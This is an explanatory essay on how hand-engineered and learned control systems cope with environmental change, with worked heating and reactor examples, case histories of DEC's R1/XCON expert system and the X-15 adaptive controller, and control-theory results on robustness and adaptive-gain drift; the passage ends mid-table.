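# Expert-designed and learned systems in changing environments

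## What counts as change, and what counts as adapting to it

Engineers have long built automatic systems from their own knowledge of a task. A thermostat, an aircraft autopilot and a set of if-then rules for sorting loan applications all rely on assumptions about the setting they will run in, and they can fail when that setting changes. Whether systems that learn from data or from trial and error cope better, as is often claimed, depends on what changed, whether the system keeps learning once it is in use, and how success is measured.

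A hand-engineered design is a controller, rule base or heuristic whose structure and settings people chose from their knowledge of the task. A learned system gets its behaviour from data or trial and error. Both contain a policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into an action. The distinction is somewhat blurry because engineers also choose what a learned system can observe and what counts as success.

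### A heating controller as an example

In many office buildings, a controller sets the temperature of the water in the radiators from a heating curve, a line that links lower outdoor temperatures to hotter water. SuisseEnergy's *Operational optimisation*, a 2022 guide from the Swiss Federal Office of Energy, recommends that when it is −8 °C outside, the water should be 60–70 °C for radiators in a building from before 1980 and 35–40 °C in one from after 2010. Whoever picks the curve is therefore assuming how well the building is insulated.

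The physics shows what the bet involves. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning, give this heat balance as the simplest useful model of a room:

C × dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q_heating + Q_internal + Q_sun

T is the room temperature and T_out the outdoor temperature. C is the heat the room stores per degree, R is the resistance of the walls and windows to heat flow, and the Q terms are the heat from the radiators, from people and equipment, and from the sun. Now some invented numbers. Suppose the building loses 200 watts for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. At 22 °C inside and −8 °C outside it loses 6,000 watts. People and computers supply 1,000 watts, so (leaving out the sun) the radiators have to supply 5,000, and an engineer sets the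 curve to match. Then the owner insulates the walls, and the loss falls to 150 watts per degree. The right amount of heating is now 3,500 watts. If the radiators kept supplying 5,000, the room would drift towards 32 °C. (A real radiator gives off less heat as the room warms, so the real overshoot would be smaller.)

New tenants with fewer computers would upset the same balance by reducing Q_internal. A milder climate is an easier case because the controller measures outdoor temperature. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) states that simple heating-curve controllers respond only to the current outdoor temperature. They therefore cannot detect new insulation or new tenants.

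The usual way to handle change is feedback. A controller with feedback measures the error, which is the gap between the actual and desired values, and acts to close it. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online summary of a textbook chapter on control, explains that this correction can keep a system working even when the system's own parameters change. The most common industrial form is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A thermostatic radiator valve is a simpler example. It closes as the room warms, whatever the source of the heat.

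Feedback can make a system unstable, and it can pass sensor noise into the system's behaviour. The strengths of the three PID terms also suit one particular plant, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that strengths chosen by the conventional rules need frequent retuning when the plant changes over time. Feedback can also hide a bad setting. SuisseEnergy warns that when a heating curve is too high, the valves keep the rooms comfortable and nobody complains, while the boiler and pipes lose more heat than they need to. In the insulated building, this failure would show up in gas use but not in a measure of comfort.

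In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model of the building, with forecasts of weather and occupancy, to plan several steps of heating ahead. It takes the first step, measures again and makes a new plan. According to Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, engineers build such models from domain knowledge, often from first principles, so MPC in its basic form is a hand-engineered design. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a reward (say, points for comfort minus the cost of fuel) and adjusts its policy to collect more. Reiter and colleagues find that MPC is used where measurements are scarce and expensive, and RL where developers can generate a lot of training data. MPC can also guarantee that it respects limits, such as a maximum water temperature,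 but only as far as its model is accurate.

Both RL and MPC can either adapt or stay fixed, depending on how they are set up. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) describes MPC as unable to correct its model when its predictions go wrong, and RL as improving by training on the building itself, though often only after an impractically long training period. This is fair to the textbook versions. But engineers can add a step that updates the MPC model from new measurements, and an RL policy that was trained in a simulator and then frozen will improve no more in the building than the heating curve does. Many real systems are also hybrids that join a learned part to a hand-engineered one. For instance, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe RL that only tunes an existing PID loop, or that chooses the target temperatures for ordinary loops to hold.

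### Which part of the task changes

"The environment changed" can mean quite different things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort them by taking a single step of a decision task apart. The world is in a state s, the system receives an observation o and carries out an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors, where the vertical bar means "given":

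p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which a system was designed or trained and those in which it is used. It occurs only if the process behind at least one of these factors changes. The first factor matters only at the start of a run, because the fourth produces every later state.

| What changes | In the heated building | Source of shift in the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues |
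|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Milder winters, different tenants | Initial state, or transition dynamics if the change comes during a run |
| Sensors | The outdoor sensor now sits in direct sun | Observation mechanism |
| Effects of actions | New insulation: the same heat warms the room more | Transition dynamics |
| Available actions | A caretaker seals a valve, or the owner adds cooling | No separate entry |
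| Goal | The owner now wants the lowest bill | Reward mechanism |
| Execution of the policy | New hardware rounds the controller's outputs | Policy implementation |

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of systems that adapt from recent experience, treats the set of actions and their meaning as a source of change in its own right. It does so because the same command may do something else after an interface changes, which makes a record of what used to work misleading.

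A shift is a change in the rules that govern an environment, not just variation within it. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step. The scene differs at every step, but the rule producing it stays the same. If the obstacles start to move two cells per step, the rule has changed. By the same reasoning, a cold night is not a shift for a heating controller whose designer allowed for cold nights.

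Some shifts don't show up in what the system observes. In another of their examples, a camera tells an agent which of two sides it is on. At first the agent starts on the left in 70% of its runs, and the camera is accurate. Later it starts on the left in only 30%, but the camera now swaps left and right, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. Both the starting positions and the camera have changed, but a monitor that tracked only the camera's statistics would detect nothing until the agent moved and the results looked wrong.

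The taxonomy is useful because a system's tolerance of one kind of change is a poor guide to its tolerance of another. A claim that a system is "robust to change" therefore can't be checked unless it names the change. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for policies that control a simulated robot hand from camera images. One learning method, PIE-G, lost about 30% of its success rate under a hard change of colours and about 81% under a hard change of camera position. Another, SGQN, lost about 64% under the colour change and 43% under the camera change. These losses are approximate because the researchers read the starting levels off published graphs. They also ran their own test in a small grid world, where learning continued after the change. The algorithm DQN recovered well when the obstacles began to move and poorly when the observations shifted by one cell, while PPO, another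 standard algorithm, did the opposite. The exact scores in this test deserve little weight, because there were only five runs per condition and results varied widely between them.

### When the change comes, and how fast

An environment can change between training and use, as when an engineer tunes a controller for one building and installs it in another. Conditions outside the range that training or design covered are called out-of-distribution. An environment that changes while the system runs is called non-stationary, and the same system can face both kinds of change. The difference matters for testing because a system may do well in a new building where conditions are steady and still fail in a building where they change.

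Changes also differ in speed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes sudden changes, such as equipment failure and the COVID-19 pandemic, from gradual ones, in which a new pattern slowly becomes predominant, and recurrent ones, in which an old pattern returns. Insulation installed over a weekend is a sudden change, a slowly clogging pipe is a gradual one, and a school that empties every summer is a recurrent one. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) notes that recurrent changes can themselves be sudden or gradual.

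How a system should use old data depends on the pattern of change. After a sudden and lasting change, it should drop old data quickly. Under slow drift, it should average over recent data to avoid chasing noise. If the old condition will return, it should keep what worked. Run and Ding therefore want each claimed memory mechanism tested on one case where old evidence should be discarded and another where it should be reused. They also ask how visible the change is. A controller that receives the message "the building is now empty" has a much easier job than one that must infer this from room temperatures, so its success is not evidence that it could manage without the message.

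### Four responses to change

One response is to use a robust design, a fixed design that works acceptably across a stated range of conditions. For example, an engineer might choose a heating curve that keeps the rooms warm enough for any plausible tenant, and accept some waste with most of them. A robust design often performs worse in ordinary conditions than a design made for those conditions, and it isn't designed to tolerate conditions outside the stated range.

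The learned counterpart is a policy trained under varied conditions and then frozen, so its parameters don't change after deployment. In domain randomization, developers vary a simulator's physical settings during training (here, the insulation and the number of people) so that one policy works across all of them. Run and Ding caution that success across these variations does not by itself show that a system can cope with a change partway through a run.

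A system can also adjust while it runs. An adaptive controller changes its own settings in response to what it measures. For example, it might estimate R from the way rooms cool at night and flatten the heating curve accordingly. Ordinary feedback does less, since a thermostat responds to the room's temperature by a fixed rule. Some learned systems are harder to classify, because their parameters stay fixed but their behaviour changes as they build up a memory of recent observations, actions and rewards. Run and Ding's survey is about these systems. Calling a system "frozen" therefore does not settle which response it uses.

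The remaining response is to change the system by retraining or redesigning it. A continual learner routinely trains on new data after deployment. A hand-engineered design relies on people to change it, such as an engineer who retunes a controller. This work counts as adaptation, and a comparison that leaves it out will understate what hand-engineered designs can do.

That engineer works slowly, however. SuisseEnergy's guide recommends lowering the heating curve by 3 °C, watching the rooms for two weeks, and continuing to correct it until a room no longer reaches its target. By the guide's estimate, the labour takes about one working day and a correct curve saves 4–6%. At 3 °C and two weeks a round, correcting a curve that is 10 °C too high would take four rounds, or about two months. One season may not be enough either. PNNL, a United States national laboratory, advises readjusting boiler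 settings during the coldest part of the winter and warns that milder weather may require another adjustment. Retuning also starts only when somebody notices a problem. The Swiss guide starts from complaints by users or rooms that stay warm at night, but a curve that is too high produces few complaints, so retuning can be delayed for years.

### Keeping score

Five measurements make a comparison clear: performance before the change, performance after it, the size of the drop, the time to recover, and the effort of retuning. An invented example shows why one of them alone is not enough. Two heating controllers receive a weekly score out of 100 for comfort and economy, and new tenants move in at the start of week 1. Controller A has a fixed design, while Controller B adjusts as it runs, with a day of help from an engineer.

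| Invented scores | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Level before the change | 70 | 90 |
| Lowest level after it | 64 | 50 |
| Size of the drop | 6 | 40 |
| Level in week 12 | 64 | 85 |
| First week back within 5 points of its old level | Not within 12 weeks | Week 5 |
| Cost of retuning | None | One working day |

B falls much further than A but ends much higher, so readers would prefer A if a report gave only the drop and B if it gave only the final level. The choice also depends on how often tenants move. Suppose B scores 50, 58, 68 and 78 in its first four weeks and 85 from then on, while A scores 64 throughout. Over four weeks, A totals 256 points and B 254. Over twelve weeks, A totals 768 and B 934. If a change of this kind came every four weeks and set B back to 50 each time, A, which never adapts, would be very slightly better.

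Percentage losses can mislead in published results too. In the figures that Wibowo and colleagues compiled for a driving simulator, a method called DrQ fell from 38 to 23 under hard weather and lighting, a loss of about 40%. A method called SRM fell from 92 to 45, a loss of about 51%, but still scored about twice as high as DrQ.

The terms "after" and "recover" also need definitions. In the grid-world test, on a scale from 0 to 1, DQN averaged 0.87 over the period following one change and 0.80 over the period following another, but by the end of those periods it scored 0.77 after the first change and 0.91 after the second. If a system dropped below its earlier average, the researchers counted it as recovered only when it reached 0.90. PPO had averaged 0.73 just before the change, so after a drop it had to climb well above its earlier average. A shared target like this measures absolute quality,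 whereas a return to the system's own earlier level measures resilience and can make a system that was poor to begin with look good.

Wibowo and colleagues combine several of their measurements into a single adaptation score, which has no term for labour or computing. This omission is serious when a comparison includes a hand-engineered system, because retuning that system takes an engineer's time, while retraining a learned one takes data, computation and perhaps weeks of cold offices during trial and error. If a test lets the learned system retrain but doesn't let the engineer adjust the controller, part of the measured gap between the two systems comes from the test's rules.

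## Case histories: expert systems and an adaptive aircraft controller

In the 1980s, companies began to use expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task, usually through if-then rules. Critics called them brittle, meaning that their performance dropped sharply after a modest change in conditions. People now make the same complaint about hand-engineered designs in general. R1, one of the best-documented expert systems, only partly supports it. R1 worked well for years at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), but a permanent staff had to keep rewriting its rules.

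### How a rule base reaches a conclusion

R1, which DEC later renamed XCON, worked out how to assemble computers from customers' orders. McDermott built it at Carnegie Mellon University and described how it worked in *The Formative Years* (1981). The program kept its rules in one part of memory and facts about the current order in another. On each cycle, it found the rules whose conditions matched the facts, chose one and applied it. This changed the facts, so different rules matched on the next cycle. If several rules matched, the program favoured the one that used the most facts, on the assumption that somebody had written it for a special case.

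Here is a short invented chain of the same kind:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller for it to the order.
2. If a controller has no place and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a disk drive's controller is in place and no cable connects them, add a cable.

Given an order for one disk drive, the program applies rule 1 and adds a controller. The controller triggers rule 2, which places it, and rule 3 then adds the cable. R1's real rules were longer. The one McDermott prints in English, for fitting a single type of module, has eight conditions.

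Suppose DEC starts to sell a drive with its controller built in. The order lists no separate controller, so rule 1 adds one. Rule 2 gives the unneeded controller a slot, and rule 3 adds a cable that has nothing to connect to. Each step follows correctly from the one before, but the result is wrong. If the new product is instead a tape drive, no rule applies and the program does nothing with it.

An engineer could write a fourth rule: if a drive has a built-in controller, record that its controller is in place. That stops rule 1, but it sets off rule 3, which still adds the cable, so rule 3 needs an exception as well. Such interactions are harder to spot in a system with thousands of rules.

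R1's design reduced the problem somewhat. It stored component descriptions in a separate database, so a new product that resembled an old one might need only a new entry, though a new type of component needed new rules. But R1 treated a step as finished once none of its rules applied. McDermott found that separate checks were unnecessary, and in 1980 his team removed about 100 rules that tested whether a step had reached its goal. This was safe as long as the remaining rules were complete. If they didn't cover a component, R1 could treat the step as finished without having dealt with that component.

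Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, describes MYCIN as a Stanford program that helped doctors choose treatments for infections such as meningitis. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, call it a shallow system. Its rules linked symptoms to diseases, but it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures the disease. They add that such systems often don't specify the limits of what their rules cover. When a disease fell outside its rules, MYCIN couldn't reason from how the body works, as a doctor can.

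### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

DEC let customers choose from a long list of options, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and planned the layout. According to Bobrow and colleagues, three earlier attempts to automate this work with conventional programs had all failed. R1 took a purchase order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added or substituted parts where necessary, and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components should go.

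The first prototype took one person about three months to build and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained about half of the knowledge it needed. He then showed its output to DEC's experts, who explained its mistakes. Within five months the number of rules had tripled, because the special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

The program kept growing after DEC began using it. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit describes the next few years from inside the company. Soloway et al. (1987) report the program's size when it was seven years old in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*.

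| Date | Rules (approximate) | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts have corrected its mistakes | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten in a new programming language | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and missing knowledge added | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC's own staff take over maintenance | Polit |
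| 1983–84 | 2,500 | In use for all VAX-11 models made in the United States | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Also covers the more complicated PDP-11 family | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | DEC is writing a successor | Soloway et al. |

The authors may have counted rules differently, and the 1986 figure may have been out of date when it appeared, so the steepness of the last step deserves little weight. The number of rules is also an imperfect measure of how much a program can do. In the 1980 rewrite, the team cut the count by a third by merging redundant rules and replacing them with general ones, and still added a few capabilities.

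R1's early record seems at first to show brittleness. In a formal test in late 1979, six experts checked its output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC expected it to soon get at least 90% of orders right. But between May and December 1980, the factory staff who supervised R1 filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders.

However, the reports overstate R1's failure. McDermott says they were spread fairly evenly over five causes: errors in the component database, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the order as entered, and confusion by the person making the report. R1 and its database were at fault in only the first three. Three-fifths of 40% is 24%, which matches the test's rate of 12 mistakes in 50 orders. The comparison is rough, since orders had become more complex by mid-1980 and one order in the test could contain two mistakes, but it suggests that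 R1 had not got worse after the test. Its rules had been incomplete from the start, and it had not improved as DEC expected because, according to McDermott, it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

Other problems came from what people wanted R1 to do. DEC had commissioned it partly to complete orders that lacked necessary parts, which were about 20% of the total. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about this feature. When a factory received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram that included the missing parts was useless for assembly. In the previous section's terms, the goal differed from the one the designers had assumed. The repair took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work, and left almost all the existing rules unchanged. McDermott counts this in favour of rule-based programs,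 since nobody had planned for the demand.

Bobrow and colleagues classify the rules that DEC added as the program grew to 3,500 rules. Slightly under 40% made major refinements to the program's knowledge, and another 10% made minor ones. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task, for instance to the layout of cables and cabinets. So roughly half of the added rules were for new machines and new tasks, which a more careful first version could not easily have covered.

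By 1986 DEC had spent over 50 person-years on the program. The company's first maintenance group had 12 people: a manager, three who collected data on components, five who maintained and extended the program, and three who worked on fitting it into the company's procedures. Most were engineers with no background in artificial intelligence, according to Polit, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for this kind of work.

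Soloway et al. report that by 1987 about half of R1's 6,200 rules changed every year, which is about 60 a week. They describe the program's performance as satisfactory but say it was becoming increasingly hard to change. DEC was writing the successor in a new language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. This problem is milder than sudden failure, but a test of accuracy would miss it. On the previous section's measures, R1 looks good for performance but poor for retuning effort.

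DEC thought R1/XCon was worth the effort. Bobrow and colleagues report that it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders by 1986, and that maintaining it was expensive but well justified by the savings. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, repeats an estimate that it saved $25 million a year.

### Why expert systems declined

If R1 was worth the money, its upkeep alone can't explain the decline of expert systems in general. People who built them mention several other causes.

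Bobrow and colleagues say that DEC almost cancelled R1 three times, because the term "expert system" led people to expect a finished expert and the prototype kept making mistakes. They point out that a new employee also needs time to learn a job. Polit describes organisational trouble at DEC after R1 had succeeded. Departments competed for the few trained researchers, and one central team had to get its money from other departments' budgets, which favoured projects with quick results.

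Shadbolt's account of Britain in 1989 is mostly about money and training. The government's funding rules made universities unattractive partners for companies, and courses produced too few people who could build a knowledge base. Many firms assigned one person to monitor the technology. When management asked for a demonstration, this person lacked the resources to build a convincing one, which confirmed management's doubts. Shadbolt also notes the opposite attitude, that building expert systems had become routine, so successes no longer counted as such. He quotes the computer scientist Alan Bundy, who in 1987 had been surprised by how many commercial problems could be solved with fewer than 100 rules on a personal computer, such as finding faults in one specialised piece of equipment. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have come from people starting to call small rule bases ordinary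 software.

Many of the founders met again three decades later. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of their session on the decline. It covers complexity, scalability and the difficulty of capturing expertise, but at least as many of the topics are about business: the size of the market, company leadership, mergers, the lack of standards and the problem of attracting executives. Brittleness was one of many concerns, and nobody has shown how much of the decline it accounts for.

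### Two proposed cures for brittleness

In *Escaping Brittleness* (1986), the computer scientist John Holland argued that expert systems cope only with narrow tasks and need people to step in after even slight changes. He attributed this to their fixed rules. Because the systems can't combine parts of old rules into new ones for a situation nobody anticipated, he concluded that they need to be able to learn.

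Holland's alternative was the classifier system, a rule base that rewrites itself. A rule's condition is a string such as 11#0, where # matches either value. Each rule has a strength, and rules that match the situation bid part of it for the right to act. A winning rule passes its bid to the rules that set up its turn. If the outcome is good, the last rule to act receives a reward. Over many runs, strength passes back along the chain to the early steps of a successful sequence. A genetic algorithm also cuts up strong rules and joins the pieces. For example, cutting 11#0 and 0#01 in the middle and swapping the ends gives 1101 and 0##0. The new rules replace weak ones and compete in the same way.

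R1's history gives this diagnosis some support. McDermott had already written in 1981 that adding knowledge bit by bit makes a rule base convoluted, given that people didn't know how to build programs that learn. In 1980 his team found generalisations by hand, in work that took about four person-months, and Holland wanted the system to find them itself. But a classifier system has to act to get the rewards it needs. For the new disk drive, it would have to propose wrong configurations until its good rules gained strength, whereas an engineer who had read the drive's specification could write the correct rule before DEC sold any.

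Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum gave a different explanation in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). A person in an unexpected situation falls back on more general knowledge or on an analogy with something quite different, but an expert system has neither. Their example was a medical program that might diagnose measles when asked about a rusty car. They proposed giving programs a very broad base of common knowledge, and Lenat had started a project called Cyc in 1984 to write one down, largely by hand.

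This explains the limits of MYCIN better than those of R1. R1 mostly lacked specific knowledge, such as how many slots a new controller takes up. A program can't work that out from general knowledge, such as the fact that two objects can't occupy the same space. A narrower remedy, which Shadbolt credits to Luc Steels, was to give each system a deep model of its own subject so that it could work out cases its rules didn't cover. Bobrow and colleagues describe a program called Sophie that did this for faults in physical devices. They judged such systems too slow for real applications at the time, because each step of reasoning covers so little of the problem.

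### The loss of the third X-15

Adaptive systems have their own ways of failing, and the best-known case, involving the X-15, is older than the argument about expert systems. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the United States Air Force flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. In a single flight it passed from dense air to almost none and back. A small movement of the tail surfaces turns an aircraft sharply in dense air but has almost no effect in thin air. The controller's gain, the size of its correction for a given error, therefore has to be high in thin air and low in dense air.

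In the first two X-15s, the pilot selected the gains of the system that damped unwanted motion. The third had an adaptive controller from Honeywell, the MH-96, which set its own. It did this without measuring the density of the air. Too much gain makes a feedback loop oscillate, so the MH-96 raised the gain until a slight oscillation appeared, which meant that the gain was about as high as it could safely go. If the oscillation grew past a set level, the controller lowered the gain, and if it faded, the controller raised the gain again. (The next section covers the mathematics of such schemes.)

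On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew the third X-15 to an altitude of about 81 km. Dennis Jenkins describes the flight in *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle* (2000), a NASA history. During the climb, an electrical disturbance, which investigators traced to an onboard experiment, degraded the controls and distracted Adams. The nose then began to drift away from the direction of flight. One cockpit instrument could show either roll or sideslip, and Adams seems to have mistaken a roll reading for sideslip, so his corrections made the drift worse. The control room had no display of the aircraft's heading, so nobody on the ground could warn him.

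The aircraft was flying almost sideways when it met thicker air at about 70 km, and it went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at about 36 km in a steep dive, still high enough to recover. The MH-96 then began a large oscillation in pitch and failed to lower its pitch gain as the air grew denser. The nose swung up and down more and more violently until the aircraft broke apart at about 20 km, killing Adams.

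The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo. It also concluded that the electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective and added to the pilot's workload. It recommended a heading display for the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo. Human factors and the electrical disturbance thus led to the spin, and the adaptive controller then took away the chance to recover, so neither pilot error nor adaptive control alone explains the accident.

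The last link matters for adaptive systems because the MH-96 could change its gain, but only by a fixed rule. Engineers had written that rule on the assumption that oscillation is a reliable guide to the right gain, which was no longer true in the dive. R1's rules failed on products that their writers had not anticipated, and the MH-96's rule failed similarly in a flight condition outside the normal range.

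### How far a single case can go

These histories are good evidence of how a failure happens. They show that R1's problem was upkeep and that an adaptive gain can get stuck, which nobody could have learned from an accuracy score or a list of crashes.

These case histories are poor evidence of how often failures happen. The fatal flight was the third X-15's 65th, and the other two aircraft made 134 flights between them without a death. If all three had been equally dangerous per flight, the chance that the programme's one fatal flight would be the third aircraft's was 65 in 199, or about one in three. The accident is therefore almost no evidence of whether the MH-96 was riskier than having the pilot set the gains.

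These cases are also not typical. The last X-15 flight with the MH-96 is famous because it ended badly, but the typical flight with that controller went much better. R1 is famous because it went well, and the typical expert system probably did worse. Of six landmark expert systems that Shadbolt lists, four never got past the prototype stage. McDermott himself thinks that DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if the team had begun with the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components.

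A case history also can't show what an alternative design would have done. Adams might have survived the dive with a fixed gain, or the lower gain needed at 36 km might have left him unable to control the aircraft higher up. A program that learned from DEC's past orders might have needed fewer than 12 people to maintain it, or just as many to check its output each time a new product arrived. Finding out would require testing both designs under the same change.

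## What theory says about fixed, adaptive and learning systems

Control theory and learning theory can compare two designs under an identical change, and some of their results are exact. Each result depends on assumptions about the system being controlled, the data or the pace of change, and these may not hold in practice.

### One plant and one fixed gain

Control engineers use the word "plant" for whatever a controller acts on. Take a chemical reactor in which the reaction speeds up as the mixture warms. Let x be the number of degrees above the target temperature and u the effect of the cooling system. A very simple model is

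dx/dt = ax + u

The constant a is the rate at which an error x grows if nothing corrects it. The controller measures x and applies u = −kx, where k is the gain. The equation becomes dx/dt = (a − k)x, so the error shrinks if k is greater than a and grows if k is smaller. The numbers in this example are invented, and time is in seconds.

If a is 1 and the engineer chooses k = 3, an error halves every 0.35 seconds. As a rises towards 3, errors take longer to shrink, and above 3 the controller fails because errors grow. For example, if a more reactive raw material raises a to 4, an error doubles every 0.7 seconds.

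The obvious remedy is a larger gain, but real actuators respond late. Suppose the cooling system has two lags of 0.1 seconds, one after the other (a valve and a pipe, for example). A strong correction that arrives late overshoots, and the next one can overshoot further. To find the limit, engineers look at the solutions s of an equation that describes the whole loop:

s³ + (20 − a)s² + (100 − 20a)s + 100(k − a) = 0

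The loop is stable if every solution has a negative real part. For a cubic like this one, this requires all the coefficients to be positive and the product of the two middle ones to exceed the last. With a = 1, 19 × 80 must exceed 100(k − 1), so k must lie between 1 and 16.2. With a = 4, k must lie between 4 and 7.2. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) derives these limits in a general form.

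An engineer who knows about the lags can therefore make the design robust by fixing the gain k at 5. This gain stabilises the reactor for every a below 5, and no constant gain works when a is 5 or more. But it won't perform equally well for every a. Under a steady extra heat input d, the error settles at d/(k − a), which is 0.25d when a is 1 but 10d when a is 4.9.

Engineers can also compute a controller instead of picking a gain. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, they supply a linear model, the strength of the noise, and penalties for errors and effort. A standard calculation gives the controller with the lowest expected total penalty. This controller includes a Kalman filter, which estimates what the sensors don't measure directly. If the sensors measure everything and no filter is needed, the optimal controller has a guaranteed safety margin. For example, it stays stable even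 if the actuator is only a little more than half as strong as the model assumes.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margin is guaranteed with the filter in the loop. His abstract consists of three words: "There are none." In his counterexample, let r be the true strength of the actuator divided by its strength in the model. The loop can be stable only if

r < 1 + 1/(fg), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and g = 2 + √(4 + n)

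where q is the penalty on errors and n the strength of the random disturbances. If q and n are both 60, f and g are both 10, and the limit is 1.01. An actuator just over 1% stronger than expected then makes the optimal controller unstable. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. A controller that is optimal for a model can be fragile off it, and there is no reason to expect better of an RL policy that developers trained in a single simulator.

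### A gain that adjusts itself

An adaptive controller can do without knowing a. One of the simplest rules is

dk/dt = γx²

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. The gain rises whenever there is an error, whether positive or negative, and stops rising once the error is gone.

With an ideal actuator, this works for any a. Dividing the equation for x by the equation for k gives dx/dk = (a − k)/(γx), and integrating that gives

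x² + (k − a)²/γ = constant

Suppose γ = 1 and a = 4, and the controller starts with k = 3 and an error of 1. The constant is then 1 + 1 = 2. The error grows from 1 to about 1.41 as k rises to 4, then shrinks to zero as k approaches 4 + √2, or about 5.4, so the adaptive rule stabilizes the plant that a fixed gain of 3 could not.

Now add a constant disturbance d, such as a feed that always arrives slightly too warm:

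dx/dt = (a − k)x + d

Once k is greater than a, the error settles near d/(k − a). This is never zero, so k never stops rising. Writing z for k − a and putting the settled error into the adaptive rule gives

dz/dt = γd²/z², so z² dz = γd² dt, so z³/3 ≈ γd²t

or (k − a)³ ≈ 3γd²t. The approximation ignores the starting value of z and assumes that the error keeps pace with its settling value. It gets better with time, because a larger gain makes the error settle faster while the gain itself changes more and more slowly.

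| Time (s) | Gain k | Error x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 15.4 | 0.07 |
| 1,170 | 16.2 | 0.07 |

The table is for a = γ = d = 1. With the two lags in the actuator, the loop loses stability when k reaches 16.2. At that point k − a is 15.2, so the time taken is 15.2³/3, or about 1,170 seconds (nearly 20 minutes). Until then, an operator who watched only the temperature would have seen it steadily improve. After that, an oscillation builds up and adds to x², which makes k rise faster and the oscillation worse.

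A smaller disturbance only delays this. With d = 0.1, the same calculation gives 117,000 seconds, or about 32.5 hours. The drift also makes the controller less able to cope with a real change. After about four minutes with d = 1, k has reached 10, which is safe as long as a stays at 1. If a then jumps to 4, the upper limit falls to 7.2 and the loop becomes unstable at once, whereas the fixed gain of 5 would have kept it stable. The rule can't bring k back down because x² is never negative.

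### The Rohrs counterexample

This failure is a simplified version of one that caused a long argument among control theorists. By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that the designer knew the plant's structure, including roughly how many lags it contained. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no physical plant meets this assumption. Every real plant has fast behaviour that its model leaves out, called unmodelled dynamics, and is also subject to disturbances.

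They simulated a plant that had two fast, well-damped lags in addition to the one the designer assumed. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the measured output and one on the command. By the cubic test above, this loop stays stable until the gain on the output reaches about 17.

One way to make the loop fail was to give it a command containing a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second. At this frequency, the plant's response lagged by half a cycle, so the adaptive corrections reinforced the error, and the system became unstable within 20 seconds. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second did not make the system unstable during the simulation.

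The other failure was slower and harder to avoid. With a constant command and a small sine-wave disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle, but the gain kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, which matches the d² in the formula above. Filtering the disturbance slowed the drift but didn't stop it.

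The counterexample showed that the stability proofs did not carry over to real plants, but not that adaptive control must fail. The researchers studied the published algorithms, and noted that the adaptive systems then in use might differ from them in ways nobody had yet analysed. Until somebody did, they recommended using such algorithms only where a known stable controller or some other backup could take over.

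### Four repairs

Since then, control theorists have mostly used a few standard repairs. Three of them change the adaptive rule, and their effects on the reactor are easy to calculate. The gains below are for γ = d = 1.

| Repair | Changed rule | Final gain at a = 1 (limit 16.2) | Final gain at a = 4 (limit 7.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | No adaptation while the error is 0.1 or less | 11 | 14: unstable |
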